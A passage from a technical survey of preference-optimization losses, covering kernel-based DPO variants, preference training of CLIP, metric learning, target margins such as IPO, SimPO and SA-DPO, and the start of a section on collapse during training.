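| DrPO | 21.8% | 9.01 Å |
| FestDPO | 29.5% | 7.44 Å |

FestDPO nearly doubled the share of β-sheet with little loss of diversity. The folding error improved less, and its average remained far above 2 Å, the usual threshold for a designable protein. ProteinMPNN supplied both the kernel's features and part of the score in that experiment, so some of the improvement may be specific to ProteinMPNN.

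### A kernel without the logarithm

DrPO, the other method in the table, leaves out the logarithm. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, designed it for training in which the generator keeps producing new images and a reward model ranks them. For each prompt, the generator usually makes 24 images, and the method forms 12 pairs from them. An image with embedding $z$ then gets the score

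$$E(z) = \gamma\sum_{j}\big[k(z,a_j^+)-k(z,a_j^-)\big],$$

where $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the better and worse image in pair $j$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This is the function $S$ from the line example, summed over pairs.

The gradient of $E$ gives each image a direction to move in. DrPO adds a second force that pulls the image towards nearby samples from the frozen reference model and pushes it away from nearby samples from the current one. It then moves the image's embedding a short way in the combined direction, treats the result as a fixed target, and trains the generator to reach it. The reward model only has to rank images, so it can be a program without a gradient, such as one that counts objects.

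Jiang and colleagues see an advantage in the force vanishing far from the data, because this stops the model from extrapolating beyond what the comparisons cover. It does little harm in their setting, since the pairs come from the current generator and are never far away. Each step also draws new pairs around the generator's new position, so the generator does not settle at the best output of 1.54. Their implementation normalizes the kernel weights and rescales the force at each bandwidth, so the line example describes their formula better than the algorithm they ran.

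On SD-Turbo, DrPO raised PickScore from 21.88 to 23.49, while a version of DPO adapted to one-step generators reached 22.02. DrPO also used PickScore to rank the images, but scores on other measures rose too. A method that used the reward model's gradients reached 24.69. With HPSv3, a much larger reward model, avoiding those gradients made each update 3.5 times as fast.

The ablations show how much the encoder can matter:

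| What varied | PickScore |
|---|---|
| SD-Turbo before training | 21.88 |
| Four kernel shapes (cosine, Gaussian, exponential, Laplacian) | 23.50–23.63 |
| 16, 24 and 32 images per prompt | 23.24, 23.53, 23.57 |
| Latent-MAE features | 23.48–23.55 |
| DINOv2 features | 22.28 |
| Raw latents, without a feature encoder | 20.52 |

The shape of the kernel made almost no difference, but using raw latents (the compressed images the generator works with) made the model worse than before training. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the features don't capture what raters care about, such as object count or layout, the update can be smooth and still have little to do with the preference. DINOv2 worked nearly as well as the default in FestDPO but much worse here, and the two experiments differed in too many ways to say why.

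When *FestDPO* ran DrPO on the fixed Pick-a-Pic pairs, it hardly changed SDXL-Turbo, raising PickScore on the HPSv2 prompts from 22.83 to 22.85. Jiang and colleagues had anticipated trouble because many datasets have one pair per prompt, often from other models, so there may be no pair near the images that the generator now produces. The comparison was not entirely fair to DrPO, however. *FestDPO* tuned DrPO's learning rate and reference weight but used the bandwidth chosen for FestDPO, and a method without the logarithm is much more sensitive to a bandwidth that is too narrow. In their own first test on fixed pairs, Jiang and colleagues found that DrPO did better than the adapted DPO.

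### Kernels on the embeddings of fixed responses

FestDPO and DrPO both apply kernels to the generator's own outputs. For language models, Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware, Kernel-Enhanced, and Divergence-Rich Paradigm for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply them to numbers computed from the two responses in the dataset. Their method, DPO-Kernels, starts from two log-ratios:

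$$z = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad z' = \log\frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,y_w)}{\mathrm{sim}(x,y_l)}.$$

The quantity $z$ compares the policy's probabilities for the two responses, and $z'$ compares how similar each response is to the prompt, according to a separate text encoder, jina-embeddings-v3. The similarity is proportional to the exponential of the cosine divided by 0.07, and the constant cancels in the comparison, so cosines of 0.80 and 0.73 give $z' = 1$. Training maximizes $\kappa(z) + \gamma\,\kappa(z')$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference, where $\kappa$ is one of several kernels.

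The prompt, the two responses and the encoder stay the same during training, so $z'$ is constant for each pair. Adding $\gamma\,\kappa(z')$ to the objective therefore has no direct effect on the policy, but it can have an indirect one if training also adjusts the kernel's settings, because both terms of the objective use them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Das and colleagues put both log-ratios inside one kernel, as $\kappa(z + \gamma z')$. The embedding term $\gamma z'$ then affects training, but only as an offset. The gradient is $\kappa'(z+\gamma z')\,\nabla_\theta z$, so the embeddings can change the size or sign of a pair's update, but the update always lies along $\nabla_\theta z$. They therefore don't train the policy to write responses closer in meaning to the preferred one.

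The same offset in the ordinary DPO loss would change a pair's weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m-\gamma z')$. At margin 0, the weight would be 0.27 instead of 0.5 for a pair with $\gamma z' = 1$, and 0.73 for a pair with $\gamma z' = -1$. Pairs where the embeddings go against the rater's choice would then get more weight, whereas Das and colleagues intend the embeddings to restrain the policy on those pairs. The length penalty of Park and colleagues is also a fixed offset, but it works in the intended direction.

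The kernels raise a more basic question. The table lists their formulas and the overall scores on a scale from 0 to 1, all with the usual KL penalty:

| Kernel | Applied to $z$ | Where it is highest | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | $z$ | As high as $z$ can go | 0.69 |
| Polynomial | $(z+c)^d$ | No limit; if $d$ is even, very negative $z$ also scores highly | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | $e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}$ | $z = 0$ | 0.79 |
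| Mahalanobis | $e^{-(z-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$ | $z = \mu$ | 0.76 |
| Spectral | $\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i z^2}\phi_i(z)$ | Depends on the functions $\phi_i$ | 0.77 |
| Hierarchical mixture | Weighted sum of the four | Depends on the weights | 0.82 |

A Gaussian kernel of $z$ has the same value at 2 and −2, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses doesn't change it. The term therefore contains no information about which one the rater chose, and maximizing it makes the two equally likely. The combined kernel has its maximum at $z = -\gamma z'$, which makes the preferred response *less* likely than the rejected one whenever the encoder agrees with the rater. The Mahalanobis version is more sensible, because with a positive $\mu$ its maximum is at a particular gap in log-probability.

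Yet Das and colleagues report that the Gaussian was the best single kernel. The published formula can't explain that result, so either the code differs from the formula or the improvement has another source. They trained Llama 3.3 on 12 preference datasets and report gains in factuality, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, while safety scores were already near the maximum. The code is a better starting point than the equations for trying to reproduce those gains.

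Das and colleagues acknowledge that one kernel tends to dominate the mixture. The weights are positive, add up to one and are trained along with the policy. For a fixed policy, the objective is a weighted average of the kernels' values, so it is highest when all the weight is on the kernel with the highest value. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, while a polynomial kernel can grow without limit, so the polynomial can dominate merely because its range is larger.

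To discourage the weights from concentrating on one kernel, Das and colleagues add a bonus for the entropy of the weights, which is highest when the weights are equal. They also arrange the kernels in a hierarchy of two groups, Gaussian with polynomial and spectral with Mahalanobis, and learn weights within and between the groups. Grouping doesn't remove the incentive to concentrate, since a weighted average of weighted averages is still highest when all the weight is on one kernel. In the run they show, the weights did settle into a mixture by epoch 200. The hierarchical version takes three to four times as much computation as DPO.

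### Similarity as the policy

An image–text similarity model such as CLIP has no likelihood of its own. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, give it one by fixing a list of captions. If $I_\theta(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $T(y)$ the embedding of caption $y$, the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{I_\theta(x)^\top T(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{I_\theta(x)^\top T(y')/\tau}},$$

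where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the policy favours the best match. This likelihood is exact, and similarity enters it through the trained image encoder, so here the similarity term is the thing being learned.

The sum over captions cancels in the margin. If the text encoder is frozen, what remains is

$$m = \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\big(I_\theta(x)-I_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)^\top\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big).$$

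This is linear in the image embedding, like the squared-distance margin, and it pushes the embedding in the direction from the rejected caption to the preferred one. That can raise another caption's score by more than the preferred caption's. Suppose the preferred caption "dog" has embedding $(1, 0)$, the rejected caption "cat" has $(0, 1)$, and "wolf" has $(0.8, -0.6)$. A step of $(1, -1)$ raises the score of "dog" by 1 and that of "wolf" by 1.4. If training continues long enough, the model will label the dog image "wolf", even though no comparison included that caption.

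Afzali and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps predictions on ordinary images close to the original model's. They mainly used the method to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP classifies the image by the word instead of the object. The correct label was the preferred caption and the written word was the rejected one. Training with DPO on 100 ImageNet classes raised average accuracy on attacked images in other datasets from 31.3% to 49.0%. The best earlier defence reached 46.3%, and KTO, a related loss that uses outputs labelled individually as good or bad, reached 51.7%. Effects on clean images were mixed. DPO lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 39.4% on a dataset of textures and raised it from 43.0% to 49.3% on satellite images.

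In another experiment, they froze both encoders and trained only a matrix $W$ that multiplies the image and caption embeddings. The similarity becomes $I^\top W^\top W\,T/\tau$, and the margin is linear in $M = W^\top W$. After training, a developer can adjust the effect by raising the singular values of $W$ to a power $t$, where $t = 0$ gives the original model and $t = 1$ applies the full change. They trained one such matrix to swap the genders in captions, then chose an intermediate $t$ at which the model favoured neither gender. The ten images retrieved for "an image of a police" went from two women and eight men to five of each. Although this is only one query, it shows that preference training can change one aspect of a similarity measure in a controlled way.

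### Learning the kernel from comparisons

In metric learning, the matrix $M$ is called a Mahalanobis metric. It sets how much each direction in the embedding space counts. FestDPO and DrPO take their metric from an encoder trained for another purpose, but metric learning can instead fit the metric to human judgements.

Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, study how many judgements this takes when the metric acts on a kernel's features instead of the raw data. (An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the possibly infinite-dimensional space of those features.) The method takes people's answers about triplets of items and learns a linear map $L$ that makes the distances

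$$d_L(x_i,x_j) = \lVert L\,\varphi(x_i)-L\,\varphi(x_j)\rVert$$

agree with the answers, where $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector that the kernel assigns to $x$. Although the space may be infinite-dimensional, the training items span only a finite part of it, and the problem reduces to fitting a finite matrix by convex optimization.

Tatli and colleagues prove that the gap in expected loss between the learned metric and the best one in its class shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The gap also grows with the size allowed for $L$, so simpler metrics need less data. For a linear kernel in $d$ dimensions, about $d^2$ comparisons are enough, which matches the number of entries in the matrix. In a noiseless simulation with a Gaussian kernel, reaching 70% accuracy took about 1,000 comparisons when the true metric depended on two directions and about 5,000 when it depended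 on ten.

These guarantees don't carry over directly to DPO. Tatli and colleagues learn a metric over fixed items from raters' judgments of similarity, not quality, while FestDPO changes the generator's outputs under a fixed metric. The results are more useful for choosing the kernel beforehand. A developer could ask people which of two images is more like a third and check how often a candidate encoder and bandwidth give the same answer.

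Tatli and colleagues recommend choosing among kernels by cross-validation because the one with the lowest error can't be determined from the theory. They compared five kernels on about 190,000 human judgements of 100 photographs of food, holding out some of the foods so that the test included unfamiliar items. The Gaussian kernel did best. However, the order of distances can't be used to choose the bandwidth of a single Gaussian kernel, because changing the bandwidth never changes which of two items is closer. In FestDPO the bandwidth still affects how the force is divided among samples, so a developer would have to compare training runs with different bandwidths on held-out prompts.

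## Setting the margin between preferred and rejected responses

The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes, so every pair keeps producing a gradient that widens its margin. With a squared-distance likelihood, this pushed the model's output past the preferred response. A target margin $\gamma$ specifies how far apart the two scores should be. In some losses $\gamma$ is a minimum, and in others it is the exact value that training aims for.

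### What a target margin does to the gradient

Subtracting $\gamma$ inside DPO's logistic loss gives $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$, and the weight on a pair becomes $\sigma(\gamma-m)$. This slides the curve to the right without changing its shape, so the push on the margin still never reaches zero. A hinge loss, $\max(0,\gamma-m)$, pushes with constant strength until the margin reaches $\gamma$ and then stops. A squared loss, $\tfrac12(m-\gamma)^2$, pulls the margin back if it goes past $\gamma$. The table shows the push at different margins, with negative numbers for a pull back:

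| Margin | Logistic, no target (DPO) | Logistic, $\gamma=2$ | Hinge, $\gamma=2$ | Squared, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0 | −3 |

The losses also respond differently to raters who disagree. If the policy can represent any margin, each loss is lowest at these values:

| Share who prefer one response | Logistic, no target (DPO) | Logistic, $\gamma=2$ | Hinge, $\gamma=2$ | Squared, $\gamma=2$ |
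|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.11 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.89 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 2 or more | 2 |

Of the losses compared here, only DPO's standard logistic loss gives margins equal to the log-odds of the raters' choices. Adding a target margin of 2 to that loss turns an 80% preference into a margin that implies about 97%. The hinge loss gives the same margin for any majority, even 51%, and the squared loss gives a margin proportional to the majority's lead over the minority.

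A finite target for the margin can prevent the overshoot in the distance examples. With the preferred output at 1, the rejected one at 0 and the reference at 0.5, the squared-distance margin was $2\mu-1$. A squared loss with a target of $\gamma=1$ puts the model's output at 1, and a hinge loss stops there if training approaches from below. A target of 2 puts it at 1.5. The right target also depends on the distance between the preferred and rejected outputs. If the reference lies midway between them, the margin at the preferred output is $\beta$ times the squared distance, so the target must be four times as large for a pair twice as far apart.

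### IPO and near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace DPO's trouble with unanimous pairs to its use of log-odds. They start from a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from the distribution behind the data, and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. Raising a response's win rate from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, which is why no value of $\tau$ can keep the policy near its reference.

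A preference can look certain when it isn't, especially with few labels. If 80% of raters prefer a response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one rater there is never any disagreement to see. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects RLHF less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks that protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

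Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(q)=q$, which can't exceed 1. In the resulting loss, each pair appears once in the order the rater chose, with a target of $1/\tau$, and once reversed, with a target of 0. The two terms combine into a squared loss around the halfway point:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

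IPO sets a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for $h$. DPO's margin is $\beta h$, so this target corresponds to a margin of ½ when $\beta=\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ the target for $h$ is 5, so fitting a pair exactly multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148.

The experiments in that paper use a few possible responses and no language model. With three responses and one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO put all its probability on the top-ranked response for every $\tau$, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference when $\tau$ was large.

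Another test is less convincing. Response A beats B 99% of the time but loses to C 75% of the time, while D beats each of the others 75% of the time. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to A's lopsided record against B. But if all pairs are equally common, the exact minimum of the DPO loss ranks responses by how often they win, which also puts D first, so the difference probably came from the sample or the optimizer.

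Like DPO's margin, IPO's target is relative to the reference, so a model can reach it and still make the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that $1/2\tau$ has to be large enough to overcome the reference's mistakes on every pair. At $\tau=0.1$, it is too small whenever the reference makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one.

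IPO's theoretical advantage has been hard to see in language models. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, generated five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. This gives one label per pair, which should suit IPO. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO had a length-corrected win rate of 38.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 46.8% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, IPO was slightly ahead, at 24.0% to 22.5%. A likely reason for the lack of a clear advantage is that ordinary training stops long before DPO's margins become extreme.

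### One constant for every pair

SimPO, the reference-free method with length averaging, puts a constant inside the logistic loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

The preferred response meets the target when its average log-probability per token exceeds that of the rejected response by at least $\gamma/\beta$, so it makes little sense to tune $\gamma$ without regard to $\beta$. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, fixed $\beta$ at 1 and chose $\gamma=0.7$ by grid search. At that setting, a typical token of the preferred response has to be about twice as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. The comparison doesn't use the reference policy, so a preferred response full of rare words has to meet the same target as one made of common phrases.

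Sun, Wu and colleagues object that a constant treats clear and doubtful pairs alike. Their method, γ-PO, gives pair $i$ its own target by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}), \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j},$$

averaged over the pairs. The first term favours small targets, especially where the current margin is small, and the second keeps the targets from becoming too unequal. Because $p$ doesn't change when every target shrinks by the same factor, an implementation also has to control their overall size.

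γ-PO therefore puts relatively more weight on pairs that the model already separates well. This helps if small margins come from bad labels, but a small margin can also mean that the model hasn't learned the pair yet. Added to SimPO, the method raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the uncorrected rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. On the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, Mistral 7B went from 20.7% to 22.9%.

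### Two thresholds

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a hinge with a sigmoid. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two responses, the margin part of their loss is

$$\max(0,\; m_h-\Delta)\;\cdot\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big),$$

with a hard threshold $m_h=1.5$, a soft threshold $m_s=1.0$ and $\kappa=2.5$. The push on $\Delta$ is about 1.2 when $\Delta$ is 0, 0.8 when it is 1 and 0.2 just below 1.5, where it drops to zero. The hard threshold is demanding, since a typical preferred token has to be about 4.5 times as likely as a typical rejected one.

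SLIME has two other terms. One raises the probability of the preferred response, which is similar to the aim of DPO-Positive, but this term always applies. The other penalizes very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, so that training doesn't suppress ordinary language that happens to occur there.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score and then the Arena-Hard score:

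| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score with all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO beat it with Llama, and the differences with the other two models are about as large as the error bars. SimPO's score of 0.7 with Gemma looks like a failed run. SimPO used $\gamma=0.2$ for all three models.

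The thresholds don't explain much of the improvement. On Gemma, removing the term for preferred responses lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the soft threshold lowered it to 5.80 and removing the hard one to 5.90. Changing an exponent in the rejected-token penalty from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score more than removing either threshold did, to 5.76 and 5.66. These results come from a single random seed, and MT-Bench is noisy. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on two sets of prompts, three times each. A reward model's scores clearly distinguished models trained on one set from those trained on the other, but MT-Bench scores varied too much to do so.

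### Semantic distance between the responses

Mohri and Zhong argue that a target margin is necessary. Consider two responses so similar that no setting of the network can separate their scores by more than 0.01. A model that gives them equal scores has a DPO loss of 0.693 on the pair, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.688. Training can therefore come within 0.005 of the minimum and still fail to rank the pair. They use examples like this to prove that, in general, getting close to the lowest achievable loss does not guarantee any level of ranking accuracy.

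With a target, they obtain the bound

$$\text{share of pairs ranked wrongly} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average of } -\log\sigma(m-\gamma)}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}.$$

An average loss of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 29% when the target margin is $\gamma=0$ and at most 9% when $\gamma=2$, though the same loss is harder to reach with the larger target. A low *absolute* loss therefore limits ranking errors even without a target. However, adding a target doesn't help with the pair in the counterexample. With $\gamma=2$, equal scores give a loss of 2.127, while the best possible model gets 2.118. The guarantee now includes a term for targets that the model can't reach, and that term is nearly 1 for this pair, so the guarantee again puts no useful limit on the error rate.

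Their practical proposal is more useful than the claim of necessity. A constant target makes the model exaggerate differences between near-synonyms, so structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) scales the target by a distance between the responses:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\tau\,d(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

The idea comes from structured support vector machines, an older method that sets a larger margin against worse errors. Mohri and Zhong use the cosine distance between text embeddings and set $\tau\approx3.4$, so that the average target is 0.7, the same as SimPO's constant. They trained Llama 3 8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen 2.5 7B on a smaller dataset from Argilla, five times each, and measured how often the models ranked test pairs correctly:

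| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, more distant half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, closer half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, more distant half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, closer half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

On 200 prompts, an automatic judge also preferred the answers of the Qwen model trained with SA-DPO to those of the DPO model 58.5% of the time.

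The gains are consistent, but they don't show that scaling the target by distance caused them. Unlike SA-DPO, SimPO has no reference policy and averages over length, and Mohri and Zhong don't report DPO with a constant target of 0.7. The largest gain is on the pairs where SA-DPO sets the smallest targets and so behaves most like DPO. That gain must come mostly from what the model learned on other pairs.

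A test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms is even harder to reconcile with Mohri and Zhong's explanation that SA-DPO relaxes the margin. DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 with a margin of 1.70, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 with a much larger margin of 6.32. DPO has no target margin, so SA-DPO's target can't be smaller. SA-DPO's target in this test must have been around 0.5, which is too small to explain such a large difference in margin, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

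The distance between two responses also doesn't measure how much they differ in quality. SA-DPO would set a large target for a slight preference between two differently worded answers, and a target close to zero for two answers that differ only in one crucial digit. Mohri and Zhong suggest edit distance for code, so that small syntax errors matter less, but a missing bracket can stop a program from running.

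### Targets that the model cannot reach

Some models can't produce a large margin. If score differences can't exceed $K$ and the target is larger than $K$, the loss stays positive even when every pair is in the right order, as with the triplet losses that never converge. In the earlier example on the unit circle, the margin was 2 at the preferred output and could not exceed 2.83. Training with a squared loss and a target of 2 would stop at the preferred output. With any target above 2.83, it would settle at the point of maximum overshoot.

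Mohri and Zhong recommend losses that grow faster for pairs far below the target, such as the cubic hinge $\max(0,\,1+\gamma-m)^3$. They compare losses by dividing the smallest loss a capped model can reach by the loss at margin zero. A lower ratio gives a tighter bound on ranking errors. With $K=1$ and $\gamma=2$, the ratio is 0.62 for the logistic loss, 0.44 for the squared hinge and 0.30 for the cubic hinge.

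In a test on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\gamma=1$ and a small adapter, DPO reached 71.6% ranking accuracy, IPO 94.5% and the cubic hinge 99.7%. The cubic hinge's almost perfect score suggests memorization, since the labels come from people who often disagree. Memorization is likely with this loss because a few wrong labels could dominate an update. For a pair with a margin of −3, its gradient magnitude is 75, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss with the same target.

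### How strongly the rater preferred one response

Raters can also say *how much* better a response is. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, they rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set the target to $\tau k$ for a preference of strength $k$, and add a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. It can enter the loss in two ways:

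$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m}{q(x)}-\tau k\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m-\tau k}{q(x)}\Big).$$

Suppose $\tau k=1$ and $q=2$. In the left-hand version, the margin has to reach 2 to meet the target. In the right-hand version, it still has to reach 1, but the loss is less sensitive to a shortfall.

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether the strength ratings carry information by hiding one rater's judgement and looking at pairs where all the others agreed on the better response. The hidden rater agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak and 100% of the time when their preferences were moderate or strong. So strength predicts agreement, but the test excludes pairs on which the other raters disagreed, and it doesn't show that a rating of 2 means a preference twice as strong as a rating of 1.

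Khorasani and colleagues fit the scale before the final training run. Five pilot models each train on four-fifths of the prompts and score the remaining fifth, and a small network then learns to predict the scale from features of the prompt. The scale stays between ½ and 2. It doesn't necessarily measure raters' uncertainty, since it can also reflect any error in the pilot models. Khorasani and colleagues prove that comparisons on a single prompt determine its scale only if the targets can't be written as differences between fixed numbers, one per response. Only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 training prompts met that condition with comparisons between distinct responses, so the scales for nearly all prompts depend on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

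The table shows how often a reward model scored each method's answers above DPO's on 800 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3.4 percentage points.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength target only | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Strength target, scale on the margin only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Strength target, scale on the whole difference | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| The same, with length averaging | 61.5% | 65.3% |
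| γ-PO added to DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |

The strength rating alone helped little. Averaging over length and learning the scale helped more, at least for the larger model. With length averaging and a constant scale, the larger model's win rate was 56.6%. Learning the scale added almost nine points on these prompts and six on a separate set of 400. On AlpacaEval, the full method had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% with a constant scale, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Khorasani and colleagues used one random seed and did not fully retune the competing methods. The pilots also add five training runs.

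### A reward model's estimate of the gap

A separate reward model $r^*$ can supply a target for each pair. Sun, Zhang and colleagues call this reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). It minimizes a distance between the policy's margin and a scaled reward gap,

$$D\big(m,\;\eta\,[r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)]\big),$$

where $\eta$ converts the reward model's units. $D$ can be half the squared difference, or the KL divergence between the preference probabilities that the two gaps imply. Every pair then has a finite target, even if it has only one label. The cost is that the policy inherits the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model disagrees with the rater about which response is better, the target is negative and training follows the reward model.

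To test such methods in a controlled way, Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat the scores of one large reward model as the ground truth. The model scores several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real users. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a random other response becomes the rejected one. The same reward model then scores the trained models, so a higher score means the algorithm is better at learning the preferences those scores define. Training on real prompts like those in the test gave better results than training on synthetic ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also report that an online version of RPO with the KL distance outperformed existing algorithms.

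### Which losses differ in substance

RPO's formula also covers many other losses, which differ only in the distance and the target:

| Loss | Distance | Target for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite |
| DPO with smoothed labels | KL | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, where $c$ is the assumed chance that a label is right |
| IPO | squared | ½ |
| Distilled DPO | squared | scaled reward gap |
| RPO | either | scaled reward gap |

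With the KL distance, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(\text{target})-\sigma(m)$. DPO's target is infinite, so the first term is 1 and the expression becomes the usual weight $\sigma(-m)$. If the labels are right with probability 0.9, smoothing them lowers the target to 2.2, which matters as much as switching to IPO.

As with the Bregman losses, the choice of distance affects the final margins only when the policy can't reach the target on every pair. The squared distance gives much more weight to extreme pairs than KL does. With a target of 2, for example, a pair with a margin of 5 gets a pull toward the target of 3 under the squared distance and 0.11 under KL.

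SimPO does not really belong to this family. Sun, Zhang and colleagues include it only for $\gamma=0$, using a reference "policy" whose log-probability is proportional to length, which isn't a valid distribution. Even then the match is loose, because subtracting a constant per token is different from dividing by the number of tokens. When $\gamma$ is positive, SimPO's target is a minimum, and training keeps pushing the margin beyond it, as in the logistic column of the first table.

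The family includes some reinforcement learning. If the policy generates several responses to each prompt during training, and the squared distance compares each response's reward with the average of the others, the gradient for $\eta=1$ is the same as that of RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO on a fixed dataset differs from RLOO because the policy doesn't generate the responses during training, the distance is different and the target is infinite.

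## Recognizing collapse during training

Collapse occurs when a model's outputs or internal representations become less varied, and a preference loss can keep falling while this happens. A target margin sets only the difference between two scores, so a model can meet its target, rank held-out pairs almost perfectly and still lose the ability to write.

### A shift common to both responses cancels

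The DPO, IPO and SimPO losses depend only on the difference between two scores, $s_w$ and $s_l$. Adding the same number $c$ to both changes nothing:

$$(s_w + c) - (s_l + c) = s_w - s_l.$$

The loss $L$ is the same for every $c$, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_l} = 0.$$

The loss always pushes the two scores equally in opposite directions, and no amount of preference data can determine their common level. In DPO, adding $c$ to both implicit rewards multiplies both probabilities by $e^{c/\beta}$. In the earlier worked example with $\beta = 0.5$, the two responses ended at 0.08 and 0.02. A shift of $c = -1$ would reduce them to about 0.011 and 0.003 at the same loss. Upward shifts are limited, because two probabilities in a ratio of 4 to 1 can't exceed 0.8 and 0.2. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as having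 two unknown probabilities but only one equation.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination" and locate it in one part of the loss. For a single labelled pair, their decomposition amounts to the identity

$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\tfrac12 m + \tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

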